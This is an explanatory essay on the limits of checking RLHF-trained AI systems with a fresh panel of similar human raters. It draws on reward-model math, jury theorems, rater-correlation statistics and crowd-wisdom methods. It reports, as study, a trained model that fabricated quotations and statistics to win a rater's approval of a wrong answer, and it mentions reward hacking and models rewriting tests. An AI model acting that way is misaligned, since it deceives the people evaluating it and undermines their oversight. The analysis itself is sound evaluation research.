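# Why a new panel of similar raters cannot reveal the errors those raters share

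## How human ratings train AI systems and what a new panel is meant to check

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of the systems' outputs. Developers use it when they cannot write a formula for a good output, such as a helpful reply or a fair summary, but can ask people which of several outputs is best. A statistical model learns to predict the answers, and the AI system then trains against those predictions. To check whether the training worked, developers commonly count how often people approve of the finished system's outputs. A fresh panel is a group of raters who come from the same pool as the original ones and work in the same way, but supplied none of the training ratings. Such a panel shows whether the predictions matched what people in the pool think. It is a much weaker guide to whether those people are right, because a mistake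 that most of the pool makes will also appear in the new panel.

### From ratings to a trained system

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT from an earlier language model, GPT-3. The researchers hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labeling company Scale AI. The contractors first wrote examples of good replies, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked four to nine replies to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine replies yielded 36 pairwise comparisons.

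From these comparisons the researchers trained a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single number. Training pushes the number up for replies that raters preferred and down for those they passed over. For a prompt x, a preferred reply y₁ and a rejected reply y₂, the reward model r minimizes the average of

−log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). The difference between two scores then stands for the log odds that a rater prefers one reply to the other. A lead of 1 point corresponds to a 73% chance of winning the comparison, a lead of 2 points to 88%. Nothing in the formula refers to whether either reply is true.

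In the last stage the language model writes replies to a further 31,000 or so prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. The algorithm maximizes, roughly,

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ),

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to the reply, π₀ is the probability under the model it started from, and β sets how heavily the algorithm penalizes drift between the two. No person rates anything during this stage. If some habit of writing earns a higher score than a rater would have given it, the habit spreads, and nobody sees it until the next round of human ratings.

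The business of collecting ratings has grown since then, but its basic form is similar. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook revised in 2026, describes vendors who deliver ratings in weekly batches, with a smaller contract lasting about six weeks and costing around $500,000. Developers also use ratings that AI systems produce, and the mix of human and AI ratings behind the latest models is not public. Lambert also notes that the reply a rater chooses is only better than the alternatives on the screen, and all of them may be wrong.

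Human raters still help both to train AI systems and to check them, and the same kind of workforce can do both. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing among the jobs it gives to workers from data work platforms.

### Correctness, approval and score

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, separate three quantities that ordinary talk of "human feedback" runs together. Correctness is what the developers want, for instance that an answer is right or a program works. Human approval is the verdict that raters give in practice, usually one person working against the clock. The reward-model score is the automatic stand-in for approval, and it is the only one of the three that training acts on directly. Put on a common scale, they are related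 by simple arithmetic:

score − correctness = (score − approval) + (approval − correctness).

If the reward model mispredicts the raters, its score differs from their approval, and this difference is reward-model error. Human misjudgment is the difference between approval and correctness when the raters themselves get the item wrong.

For example, in one test item that Wen and colleagues reproduce, the language model had to answer a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The question was about the effect of redirecting funds toward open-access journals, which are free to read. According to the answer key, the correct option was that the change could improve the publications overall. The trained model chose the other option, that publishers would end up with more money, and supported it with what looked like quotations from the passage, including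 named researchers and sums in the billions of dollars. Wen and colleagues classify the statistical evidence as fabricated. Even if they were real, the figures would have little bearing on publishers' income, because they concern national economies. The rater still agreed with the reply and gave the statistics as a reason.

Suppose the reward model scores this open-access answer highly. If most raters would look for the quotations in the passage, fail to find them and reject the reply, the high score is the reward model's error. It has learned that figures and quotations tend to win approval, but not that raters check them. If most raters would accept the reply, the reward model has predicted their judgment correctly, and the score is wrong entirely because the raters would misjudge the reply.

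An error of that second sort is a shared blind spot when most members of a rater population make it on the same items for the same reason. If a rater approves the open-access answer because of a slip of the mouse, the next rater will probably not repeat the mistake, but raters who approve it because they assume a precise figure with a named source has already been checked are making a common one. To tell which of these happened, we would need the verdicts of many raters and some idea of why they gave them, and Wen and colleagues print a single approval.

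Much of the literature treats reward-model error and human misjudgment as a single gap. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines a "proxy gap" as the true objective minus whatever reward the training uses. It describes raters who favor replies that agree with them, or long replies because length looks like thoroughness, and confident invented explanations that earn more reward than admitting uncertainty would. The proxy gap covers all of these cases, but using one term obscures a choice developers face. Reward-model error calls for a better predictor of the raters' judgments. When the raters themselves are wrong, a more faithful reward model would only copy their mistakes more exactly, so developers need better judgments for it to predict.

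When an AI system exploits either gap, people usually call it reward hacking. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, an essay on the forum mirror GreaterWrong, points out that the term also covers models that cheat on a task whose scoring they can see, for example by rewriting the tests for a program. That behavior is a different subject because it need not come from a flawed training reward.

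### What the panel's verdict implies

The fresh-panel check starts with outputs that the reward model scores highly, because training makes those outputs common. New raters from the same population judge them under the same conditions, and the developers compare their verdicts with the model's scores.

| Verdict on a highly scored output | What follows | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The panel rejects it | The reward model overrated it: reward-model error | Whether the output is in fact wrong, since raters also reject correct answers |
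| The panel approves it | The reward model predicted these raters correctly | Whether the output is correct or exploits a shared blind spot |

A rejection points to a problem only if it comes from a clear majority of the panel. The contractors who supplied InstructGPT's training ratings agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons, so one rater's dissent is close to noise. Approvals are harder to use because the open-access answer and a sound answer with real quotations can both fall in the bottom row of the table, and more approvals of the same kind would leave them both there.

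Ouyang and colleagues ran something close to this check. They hired a separate set of labelers from the same vendors, none of whom had produced training data, and found that these people preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's at about the same rate as the original labelers did. In a related test, they split their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four of the groups and predicted the preferences of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the left-out group, against 72.4% on the labelers whose ratings had gone into training. These results support their conclusion that the models had not simply overfitted to the preferences of the people who trained them. The results also show that the old and new labelers had similar preferences, which is a reason to expect both groups to overlook some of the same things.

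Three years earlier, several researchers at the same company had described this limit. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people who had trained it. They argued that good ratings would show that the model matched those people's judgments, but not whether the judgments captured what anyone cared about.

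The researchers had trained a model to summarize Reddit posts and news articles, and labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for the posts and 84% for the articles. When the researchers read the summaries, they found that the model was mostly copying whole sentences from the source. The preference rates alone did not show this and suggested a model far better than human writers. The researchers suspected that labelers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy, since that is much easier than checking a paraphrase. Most of the copied summaries the researchers examined were in fact accurate, so the labelers had not been fooled about the facts, but they had rewarded a poorer notion of a good summary than the one the researchers had in mind.

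### Why developers use it anyway

A new panel is cheap compared with the alternatives. Wen and colleagues paid between $1.50 and $3 for each judgment on the question-answering task, so one judgment on each of 500 outputs would cost at most $1,500. Using several experts with no time limit would be a better standard, but they describe it as too expensive for large-scale training or evaluation. A developer who has bought training ratings also already has a vendor, instructions and a rating interface.

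The panel also consists of real people, whereas an automated benchmark measures only what its designers thought to include. There is a market for human judgments of models. In *Lecture 8* of a course built on the textbook, Lambert reports that Arena, a company that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of replies, reached annualized revenue of about $100 million in 2026.

The check does catch reward-model error, which remains common. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested models that predict human preferences on a range of known biases and found that the models' choices went against the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. Better training data does not permanently solve the problem. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes retraining a reward model on examples of exploits found in an earlier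 training run. The system trained against the new reward model also found ways to exploit it, most of them new. That experiment tracked quality with a benchmark instead of a human panel, but a panel is suited to finding such exploits, provided that people can see what is wrong. Wen and colleagues make the same point about harm, noting that when an output fools only the reward model, people can still recognize it as bad and refuse it.

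### The raters and their working conditions

By definition, a fresh panel has the same rater population and rating conditions as the original panel, though either can change without the other. The rater population is the pool of people from which the raters come, along with the knowledge, habits and biases they share. The rating conditions are the time, information, tools and question format the raters get. Either the population or the conditions can lead most of a panel to make the same mistake.

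Raters may have approved the open-access answer for either reason. Perhaps people in that pool trust statistics with a name attached and would accept the answer however long they had, in which case different raters are needed. Or perhaps the three-minute limit that Wen and colleagues set is too short to search for a quotation in a passage averaging about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). If the same people would have rejected the answer after half an hour, they only need more time. Ziegler and colleagues faced a similar ambiguity with their copied summaries. They told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but did not mention copying, so what looks like the labelers' bad habit may be partly the result of incomplete instructions.

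Actual studies seldom hold both things fixed. Ouyang and colleagues gave their original labelers a screening test but didn't give it to the new ones. They also told labelers to prioritize helpfulness when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. Wen and colleagues trained one of their reward models on judgments that people had made without a time limit and another on votes from Chatbot Arena. They then had freelancers judge the resulting answers with three minutes per question, and found that these raters approved wrong answers more often after the training than before it. Such changes can make a check more informative, since raters with new instructions or a different background may notice what the first group missed. They also make the top row of the table harder to interpret. When a panel with more time rejects a highly scored output, the reward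 model may have accurately predicted the judgments of the original, hurried raters, in which case the rejection is evidence against their judgment rather than against the reward model.

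## Why adding similar raters removes random error but not shared error

A new panel differs from the original raters only in its members, so it can correct only the errors that vary from person to person. We can see how much error remains by splitting a rating into parts.

### The parts of a rating

Suppose raters score outputs on a scale from 0 to 10. The score that rater j gives to output i is

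yᵢⱼ = qᵢ + sᵢ + eᵢⱼ.

Here q is the output's true quality, s is the rater population's average error on that output, and e is how far rater j's rating is from the population's average, perhaps because of a slip or personal taste. The open-access answer from the previous section, with its invented statistics, might deserve a 2. If the population would give it a 7 on average, s is 5, and a rater who gives it a 6 has an e of −1.

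When n raters work separately, their mean score is q + s plus the mean of their n individual departures. The departures average zero over the whole population, so they tend to cancel, and their mean has a standard deviation of σₑ/√n, where σₑ is the standard deviation for a single rater. If σₑ is 2 points, the mean of four raters typically differs from q + s by about 1 point, and the mean of 100 raters by about 0.2. The mean for the open-access answer approaches 7 as raters are added, but a sound answer with q = 7 and s = 0 can receive exactly the same scores. Another hundred raters from the same pool would have new values of e but the same s.

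Agreement among the raters does not separate the two cases either. Across many outputs, and provided that q, s and e vary independently, the correlation between two raters' scores is

(var q + var s) / (var q + var s + var e).

If there is no shared error, and quality has a variance of 4 and individual noise a variance of 1, the correlation between raters is 0.8. The correlation is also 0.8 if quality has a variance of 1, shared error 3 and noise 1, but then three quarters of the variation the raters agree about is error. An error that spreads through the pool of raters raises agreement because var s is in the numerator of the correlation. Low agreement is a good reason to hire more raters, because it means that e is large, but high agreement means only that adding more of the same raters would change little.

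### Ordinary and persuasive mistakes

Many checks ask for a verdict instead of a score. Shared error then takes the form of a high chance that any given rater will approve a particular wrong answer. Imagine that wrong answers come in two kinds. Each rater approves an ordinary wrong answer with probability 0.2 and a persuasive one, like the answer with the invented quotations, with probability 0.7. If five raters vote independently on an answer that each approves with probability p, the chance that a majority approves it is

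10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

This is about 6% for p = 0.2 and 84% for p = 0.7. The table gives the same calculation for other panel sizes. Its last two columns show the panel's false positive rate (the share of all wrong answers that it approves) when persuasive answers make up 2% or 60% of the wrong ones.

| Raters | Approve an ordinary wrong answer | Approve a persuasive wrong answer | False positive rate, 2% persuasive | False positive rate, 60% persuasive |
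|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 70% | 21% | 50% |
| 5 | 6% | 84% | 7% | 53% |
| 25 | under 0.1% | 98% | 2% | 59% |
| Limit | 0% | 100% | 2% | 60% |

A majority vote amplifies whatever most raters are inclined to do. Most raters tend to reject ordinary wrong answers, so enlarging the panel removes nearly all the mistakes on them. But they tend to approve persuasive wrong answers, and a larger panel makes that approval nearly certain.

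Now let a developer train a language model on these raters' judgments. The reward model learns, correctly, that they like persuasive answers better, and training shifts the model's output toward such answers. If their share of the wrong answers rises from 2% to 60%, the false positive rate of a five-person panel goes from

0.98 × 0.058 + 0.02 × 0.837 ≈ 7%

to

0.40 × 0.058 + 0.60 × 0.837 ≈ 53%.

The raters are as careful as before, and only the mix of answers they see has changed. Even if training cuts wrong answers from 40 to 20 per 100 outputs, the number the panel approves rises from three to about ten.

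Even a weak preference for persuasive answers can produce a shift of that size. The policy that maximizes the training objective in the previous section multiplies the starting odds between two replies by exp(Δ/β), where Δ is the difference in their rewards and β is the weight on the penalty for drift. Going from 2% to 60% multiplies the odds by about 73, which requires Δ/β to be 4.3. With β at 0.1, a reward lead of 0.43 points is enough, which corresponds to winning only 61% of comparisons. Real training runs usually stop short of the maximum, so the shift may be smaller, but it goes in the same direction.

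A panel's error rate depends on the tasks as well as the raters, so the 7% that a developer would have measured before training may not hold afterward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* illustrates this with court cases, where people may be right about guilt more often than not overall, but wrong more often than not when a lying witness seems honest. Training on approval changes the mix of tasks by making the answers that raters wrongly approve more common. The developer could correct for this by measuring the approval rate for each kind of wrong answer and applying those rates to the new mix. But that would require knowing which answers are wrong, which is what the panel was supposed to find out. Training may also produce kinds of persuasive answers that nobody had seen when the rates were measured.

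### Condorcet's theorem and shared evidence

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved that adding voters (keeping the total odd, to avoid ties) makes the majority more likely to choose the correct one of two options, provided that each voter is right with the same probability, greater than one half, and that the voters are right or wrong independently of one another. The probability of a correct majority approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. Five voters who are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority 94% of the time, and 25 of them do so more than 99.9% of the time.

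Raters who never talk to each other can still fail the independence condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that votes that do not influence one another can still have common causes, such as evidence that all the voters see, concepts and methods they all learned, and circumstances like noise or heat that affect everyone's judgment. Raters working separately on different computers share all of these causes. The learned concepts belong to the rater population, and the other causes belong mostly to the rating conditions.

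In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) revise the theorem so that the jurors' votes share one common cause. They draw the two models as networks in which an arrow means that one thing directly affects another. X is the true state of the world (guilty or not guilty), V₁ to Vₙ are the jurors' votes, and E is the body of evidence presented in court.

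| Model | Network |
|---|---|
| Condorcet | X → V₁, V₂, …, Vₙ |
| Dietrich and List | X → E → V₁, V₂, …, Vₙ |

In Condorcet's network the truth affects each juror's vote separately, as if each juror had viewed the crime scene from a different place and found a new piece of evidence. In the revised network the truth affects the votes only through the evidence, E. In such networks, once the values of a variable's direct causes are fixed, the variable is independent of everything it does not affect. The votes in the revised network are therefore independent given the evidence, but not given the truth alone. Dietrich and List illustrate this with an observer who knows that a defendant is guilty and learns that the first ten jurors voted to acquit. The observer should conclude that the evidence is badly misleading and expect the eleventh juror to acquit as well. Under Condorcet's assumption, the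 first ten votes would not help the observer predict the eleventh.

Competence also has a new meaning in this model. For every body of evidence there is an ideal vote, the one that the best possible reading of that evidence would support, and each juror has a better than even chance of casting it. The ideal vote can be wrong. In one of the paper's examples, the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, and even a perfect reader of the evidence would be misled. Let m be the probability that the evidence is misleading in this sense, and let M be the probability that a majority of an odd-sized jury casts the ideal vote. When every body of evidence is equally easy to read, the probability of a correct majority is

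(1 − m)M + m(1 − M).

As the jury grows, M approaches 1 and the expression approaches 1 − m, the probability that the evidence is not misleading. Dietrich and List prove that this limit also holds when some evidence is harder to read than the rest. If m is 10% and each juror reads the evidence correctly 80% of the time, a jury of five is right about 85% of the time, and a larger jury can't be right more than 90% of the time.

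The same limit applies to how confident anyone should be in a unanimous verdict. Suppose guilt and innocence start out equally likely, and the evidence is misleading 10% of the time whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. A unanimous vote to convict can then raise the probability of guilt to at most 90%, however large the jury is. Dietrich and List conclude that if conviction requires 95%, even ten million unanimous jurors would not be enough.

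For raters, X is whether an output is correct, and E is what they can see of it. If a time limit keeps raters from reading most of the source passage, E could mislead even an ideal reader, and adding raters would not change E. If raters have seen enough to reject the output but most approve it anyway, they have misread sound evidence. Dietrich and List's competence condition rules this out, since it requires each juror to have a better than even chance of reading any evidence correctly. Their model therefore fits errors caused by the rating conditions better than errors caused by the raters' own habits.

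Later theorems also cover habits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one from 2013 that allows the voters' chance of being right to fall below one half in some circumstances, as long as it exceeds one half by any given margin at least as often as it falls short by that margin. Larger groups are then still more reliable, but their circumstances limit how reliable they can become. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the limit without that condition. As the group grows, the probability of a wrong majority tends to the probability that the shared causes push each voter's chance of being right below one half. For the wrong answers in the table above, this is the share that are persuasive, 2% before training and 60% after. The circumstances after training are far from meeting the 2013 condition, and a larger panel does worse than a single rater.

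### What a correlated panel is worth

The decomposition of a rating also shows how many independent raters a panel is worth. A single rater's error is s + e. Assume for now that s averages zero across outputs, and write r for the correlation between two raters' errors (no longer for the reward model). Then r = var s / (var s + var e). The error in the mean of n ratings has variance var s + var e/n, which equals the variance for a single rater multiplied by (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Independent raters would reduce it to 1/n. The panel is therefore as precise as a smaller number of independent raters,

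n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

As the number of equally correlated raters grows, the number of independent raters they are worth approaches a ceiling of 1/r, where r is the correlation between any two of them. Clemen and Winkler (1985) analyzed the general problem in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and described the upper bounds as remarkably low. Broomell and Budescu (2009) restate their result for equally correlated experts in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*. At r = 0.1, the ceiling is ten independent raters. Five raters are worth 3.6 independent ones, and a hundred are worth 9.2.

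Many recent studies measure shared error in panels of AI judges, which developers use in place of human raters. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, in 1,000 cases with known labels. The mean correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the judges were unanimous, they were still wrong 9% of the time. More accurate judges are not necessarily more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that three leading models from different companies were each right on 91–93% of a set of comparisons, but their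 errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only about 1.4 independent judges.

Both studies needed trusted labels to calculate r, because votes alone don't show which verdicts are wrong. Suppose that on every item, 80% of a population favors one verdict and 20% favors the other. Two raters then agree on 68% of items. The next table keeps those votes fixed and changes only the answer key.

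| According to the answer key, the majority is | Error rate of one rater | r | Ceiling 1/r |
|---|---|---|---|
| right on every item | 20% | 0 | none |
| right on 90% of items | 26% | 0.17 | 5.9 |
| right on half the items | 50% | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| wrong on every item | 80% | 0 | none |

Agreement is 68% in every row, so a developer who has only the votes cannot tell which row applies. This is easy to miss because published correlations are often between raters' opinions, not their errors. Broomell and Budescu cite a study in which 13 managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine used the same five pieces of information to forecast how many pages the magazine would sell in a year. Their forecasts had a mean correlation of 0.60. The forecasters may have agreed because they all followed real changes in the business or because they all relied on the same misleading figure. Putting 0.60 into the formula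 for n_eff would treat any knowledge they shared as shared error.

Broomell and Budescu also explain why raters with different habits can still agree. In their model, each judge forms an opinion by weighing several cues and adding some noise. The correlation between the cues has the largest effect on how much the judges agree. If one judge relies only on one cue and another only on a second, and neither adds noise, their opinions are exactly as correlated as the two cues. Similarly, a rater who looks for citations and a rater who looks for a confident tone will approve the same replies if training has produced replies with both, so a pool with seemingly varied habits can still supply few independent verdicts.

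Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset, roughly twice the figure for the AI judges. But this estimate leaves out errors that most people share, because the correct label in these datasets is whatever the majority of 100 human annotators chose. If most people misread a sentence in the same way, the misreading becomes the correct label and the few who read it properly count as mistaken. The comparison may still be evidence of how AI judges differ from people.

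The last row of the table, where the majority is wrong on every item and r is nevertheless zero, shows a further limit of the formula. Correlation measures whether two raters' errors rise and fall together around their average. An error that is equally strong on every item does not rise or fall, so it adds nothing to r, however large it is. If every rater gives every output 3 points too many, the errors of a large panel can be nearly uncorrelated and its mean extremely precise, and the mean is still 3 points too high. If s has an average of b across outputs, the mean squared error of the panel's score is

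b² + var s + var e/n.

The effective number of raters measures the loss of precision from the last two terms but does not include b, a bias in one direction. A high r also does not necessarily make majorities wrong. If raters are right 90% of the time on half the items and 60% of the time on the other half, their errors have a correlation of 0.12, which limits any panel to the precision of about eight independent raters. Yet the majority of a large enough panel is right on every item, because most of the population is.

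Hossain and colleagues produced a case in which the measured correlation fell while the majority became less reliable. They held the votes of ten AI judges fixed and reversed the reference labels on up to 20% of 2,000 comparisons. They chose comparisons on which judges biased by the order of the replies supported the same reply, and the majority was wrong on nearly all of the reversed ones. As the share of reversed labels rose from 5% to 20%, the accuracy of large majorities fell from 90% to 79%. The correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the panel appear equivalent to 6.0 independent judges instead of 3.4. This shows that a panel can have a lower correlation and still be less reliable, but the reversals were artificial, so it does not show how often that happens in practice.

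Training can also turn shared error that averages zero into a bias. Suppose a reward model perfectly predicts q + s, the quality of a reply plus the raters' shared error. It scores 100 replies of equal quality, whose shared errors have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point. The highest-scoring reply will have, on average, a shared error of about +2.5 points. A developer who checked the raters on ordinary replies would find no tendency to overrate, and a new panel of similar raters would also give the winning reply a high score.

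### More copies of the same newspaper

Wittgenstein describes a similar mistake in more general terms in section 265 of the *Philosophical Investigations*. He discusses someone who tries to check a remembered timetable against another memory of it. *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* summarizes his objection that justifying something means appealing to something independent. It compares this person to someone who buys several copies of the same newspaper to confirm a headline, which would appear in every copy even if it were false.

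Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, gave the problem its name. An argument is epistemically circular when it defends the reliability of a source of belief with premises that come from that source. Alston's example is a person who reports a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. We could check the report by looking ourselves, but then we would be relying on eyesight to show that eyesight is reliable. Asking somebody else to look hardly changes the logic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* describes a later example from Jonathan Vogel, in which a driver tests a fuel gauge by repeatedly reading it, inferring the fuel level from the reading, and noting that the two match. A developer does the same when they use raters' verdicts to decide which outputs are correct and then count how often raters approve correct outputs.

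Alston thought such arguments could have value despite being circular. If eyesight can justify a belief without our first proving that eyesight is reliable, then a long record of successful looking can support its reliability. But on Alston's account, the argument cannot persuade someone who really doubts the conclusion, because that person has the same doubt about the premises. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the related proposal that a circular argument cannot remove a specific reason for distrust. Both points count against the new panel, even on Alston's lenient view. Before training, a developer might reasonably trust raters by default. After training, the developer has a specific reason for doubt, because the outputs have been selected to win the approval of people like these raters. More approval from similar people does not remove that doubt.

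A developer can run a program or look up a fact without asking the panel, whereas Alston was discussing sources that we cannot check without using them, so the comparison with eyesight is too pessimistic in one respect. The newspaper comparison also goes too far, because raters are not identical copies, whose errors are perfectly correlated and a hundred of which are no more informative than one. If five raters each approve a persuasive wrong answer with probability 0.7, at least one of them objects 83% of the time, and that rater may have noticed the missing quotations. A majority vote discards the objection, though other ways of questioning the same raters can sometimes recover what the objector knew. The objection alone is weak evidence, because if each rater mistakenly rejects good answers with probability 0.2, at least one of the five will object to a good answer 67% of the time.

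## What the same raters can reveal when the question or the item is changed

If a lone objector knows what is wrong with a popular answer, developers may just need a better way of questioning the raters they already have. Some methods get more information from the same population by asking an extra question, showing a different version of the output or supplying information that raters lacked. Applying better statistics to the same votes has helped much less. All of these methods rely on assumptions that can fail when raters share a blind spot.

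### Predicting the other raters

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) ask each person which answer is right and what share of other people will choose it. Their rule picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted, which they call the "surprisingly popular" answer.

The main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose that 60% of people say yes, and that 90% would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital. People know both figures but don't know which situation they are in, so they predict that between 60% and 90% will say yes. The actual share is 60%, which is lower than predicted, so "no" is surprisingly popular.

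A fuller version of the example shows why the extra question is necessary. Everyone starts with the same belief, that the chance of Philadelphia being the capital is 7/12, and then receives a private clue. The clue points to yes for 20 people in 21 if Philadelphia is the capital, and for two in three if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, someone whose clue points to yes should have a confidence of

(7/12 × 20/21) / (7/12 × 20/21 + 5/12 × 2/3) = 2/3,

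and should therefore predict that the share of yes votes will be

2/3 × 20/21 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 6/7.

Someone whose clue points to no ends up 5/6 confident in no, and predicts that 5/7 of people will vote yes. The table compares this with a question about Columbia, which is the capital of South Carolina. For the Columbia question, people start with a belief of 1/3, and the clue points to yes for two people in three if Columbia is the capital and for one in six if it isn't.

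| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| People who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters in yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters in no | 83% | 83% |
| Share of yes votes that yes voters predict | 86% | 50% |
| Share of yes votes that no voters predict | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | no | yes |

The surprisingly popular answer is correct in both cases. The votes and confidence levels are identical, so no rule that uses only those could get both questions right. The raters' predictions of how others will answer distinguish the two cases without an answer key.

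Prelec and colleagues prove that, on a two-answer question, people will on average underestimate the vote for the correct answer. The proof assumes an unlimited number of people who share a starting belief and reason by Bayes' rule. Their clues must be independent of one another given the truth, and they must know how common each clue would be if either answer were correct. Each person votes for an answer when their confidence in it passes a fixed threshold, and at least some people must vote for the wrong answer. Under these conditions, the correct answer gets a larger share of the vote than it would if it were wrong. Each person predicts a weighted average of those two shares, so their prediction can't exceed the larger one, which is the actual vote.

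The theorem can still hold when everybody sees the same misleading fact, such as Philadelphia's fame, because that fact can be part of the common starting belief. But some people must also have private clues that bear on the truth.

In tests on 490 two-way judgments about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the surprisingly popular rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The art questions involved something close to a shared blind spot. Most people know that expensive artworks are rare, so they guess low when they don't recognize a piece, and a majority vote counts this shared knowledge once for every voter. For a work worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of correctly placing it above $30,000, but the majority of the professional panel did so only 10% of the time. The rule corrected for this by accepting the higher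 price when only about 25% of people voted for it.

The rule works only if a minority know something and also know that others don't. Suppose 70% of raters approve the open-access answer. The other 30% have looked for the quotations and realize that few people would bother, so they predict 75% approval. Those who approve predict 85%. The average prediction is 82%, well above the actual 70%, so rejection is surprisingly popular and the rule selects it. Suppose instead that nobody checked the quotations, and 30% rejected the answer because they disliked its style. They have no particular reason to think they are in the minority. If they predict 55% approval and the approvers predict 75%, the average is 69%, and the rule selects the wrong answer by one point. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that when the evidence available to people is incomplete or misleading, the answer that fits it best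 may be wrong.

For the rule to help, people also need some idea of what others think. Aurelien Baillon, an economist quoted in MIT News' *Better wisdom from crowds*, points out that if everyone predicts an even split, the surprisingly popular answer is just the majority answer. Something like this may have happened with the general knowledge questions, where the average prediction was between 40% and 60% on 81% of items. The rule cut errors by only 14% on those questions, compared with 48% for state capitals.

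Rutchick, Ross and colleagues tried the rule on forecasts, with less success, in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (2020). When psychology students predicted the winners of 216 American football games, the rule was right 51.4% of the time and the majority 53.9%. Among students who scored in the top fifth on a quiz about the sport, the rule did slightly better than the majority, 60.2% to 59.0%, a difference of two and a half games (a tie counts as half). In a second study, on 110 US election races, the rule also beat the majority among people who had done well on a politics quiz. Among people who described themselves as extremely knowledgeable, it did worse than the majority, 71.8% to 77.3%. Football results depend partly on chance, so they are a harder test than questions about capitals. Still, the two studies suggest that a developer should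 select raters by testing what they know, which requires some questions with known answers.

Other researchers have adapted the rule to tasks closer to AI training. Hosseini, Mandal and colleagues, in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, extend it to rankings, the form in which InstructGPT's raters gave their judgments. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) adapts it to combine answers from several language models, partly because older versions can fail on that task. The rule is also harder to apply when raters judge a trained system's output. The theorem requires people to know how often others would approve an answer if it were wrong, and training on approval raises that rate, perhaps without the raters realizing it.

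### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Medical researchers often have to evaluate diagnostic tests for a disease when no perfect test exists to compare them with. For this they use latent class models, which treat each patient's true condition as a hidden variable and estimate it from the pattern of test results. The same method can be applied to raters. Let w be the share of outputs that are wrong, aⱼ the chance that rater j rejects a wrong output, and bⱼ the chance that rater j approves a correct one. If the raters' errors are independent given the truth, the probability that the first two of three raters reject an output and the third approves it is

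w a₁a₂(1 − a₃) + (1 − w)(1 − b₁)(1 − b₂)b₃.

Three raters can produce eight patterns of verdicts, and a computer searches for the values of w, a and b that best reproduce how often each pattern occurred. Nobody has to say which outputs are correct, but the analyst has to assume that the raters do better than chance, because a solution that swaps right and wrong verdicts would fit equally well.

In effect, the method infers accuracy from agreement, so it depends heavily on the independence assumption. Suppose 60 of 100 outputs are correct, 24 are wrong but persuasive, and 16 are obviously wrong. Every rater approves the correct and the persuasive outputs and rejects the other 16. The raters then agree on everything, and the model fits their verdicts exactly if w is 16% and the raters are flawless. In fact 40% of the outputs are wrong and the raters approve 60% of those, but no check of the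 model's fit could reveal this.

Real raters disagree more than this, so a violation of the assumption may leave some trace. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, examined how well the usual checks detect such violations. They simulated about half a million data sets with four medical tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients, and fitted a model that wrongly assumed independence. The checks detected a problem with the model in 65–74% of cases, but they identified the correlated pair in only 10–12% and wrongly flagged the other two tests in 50–65%. More data increased the false alarms. With 5,000 patients instead of 500, one common check flagged the wrong pair 80% of the time instead of 47%.

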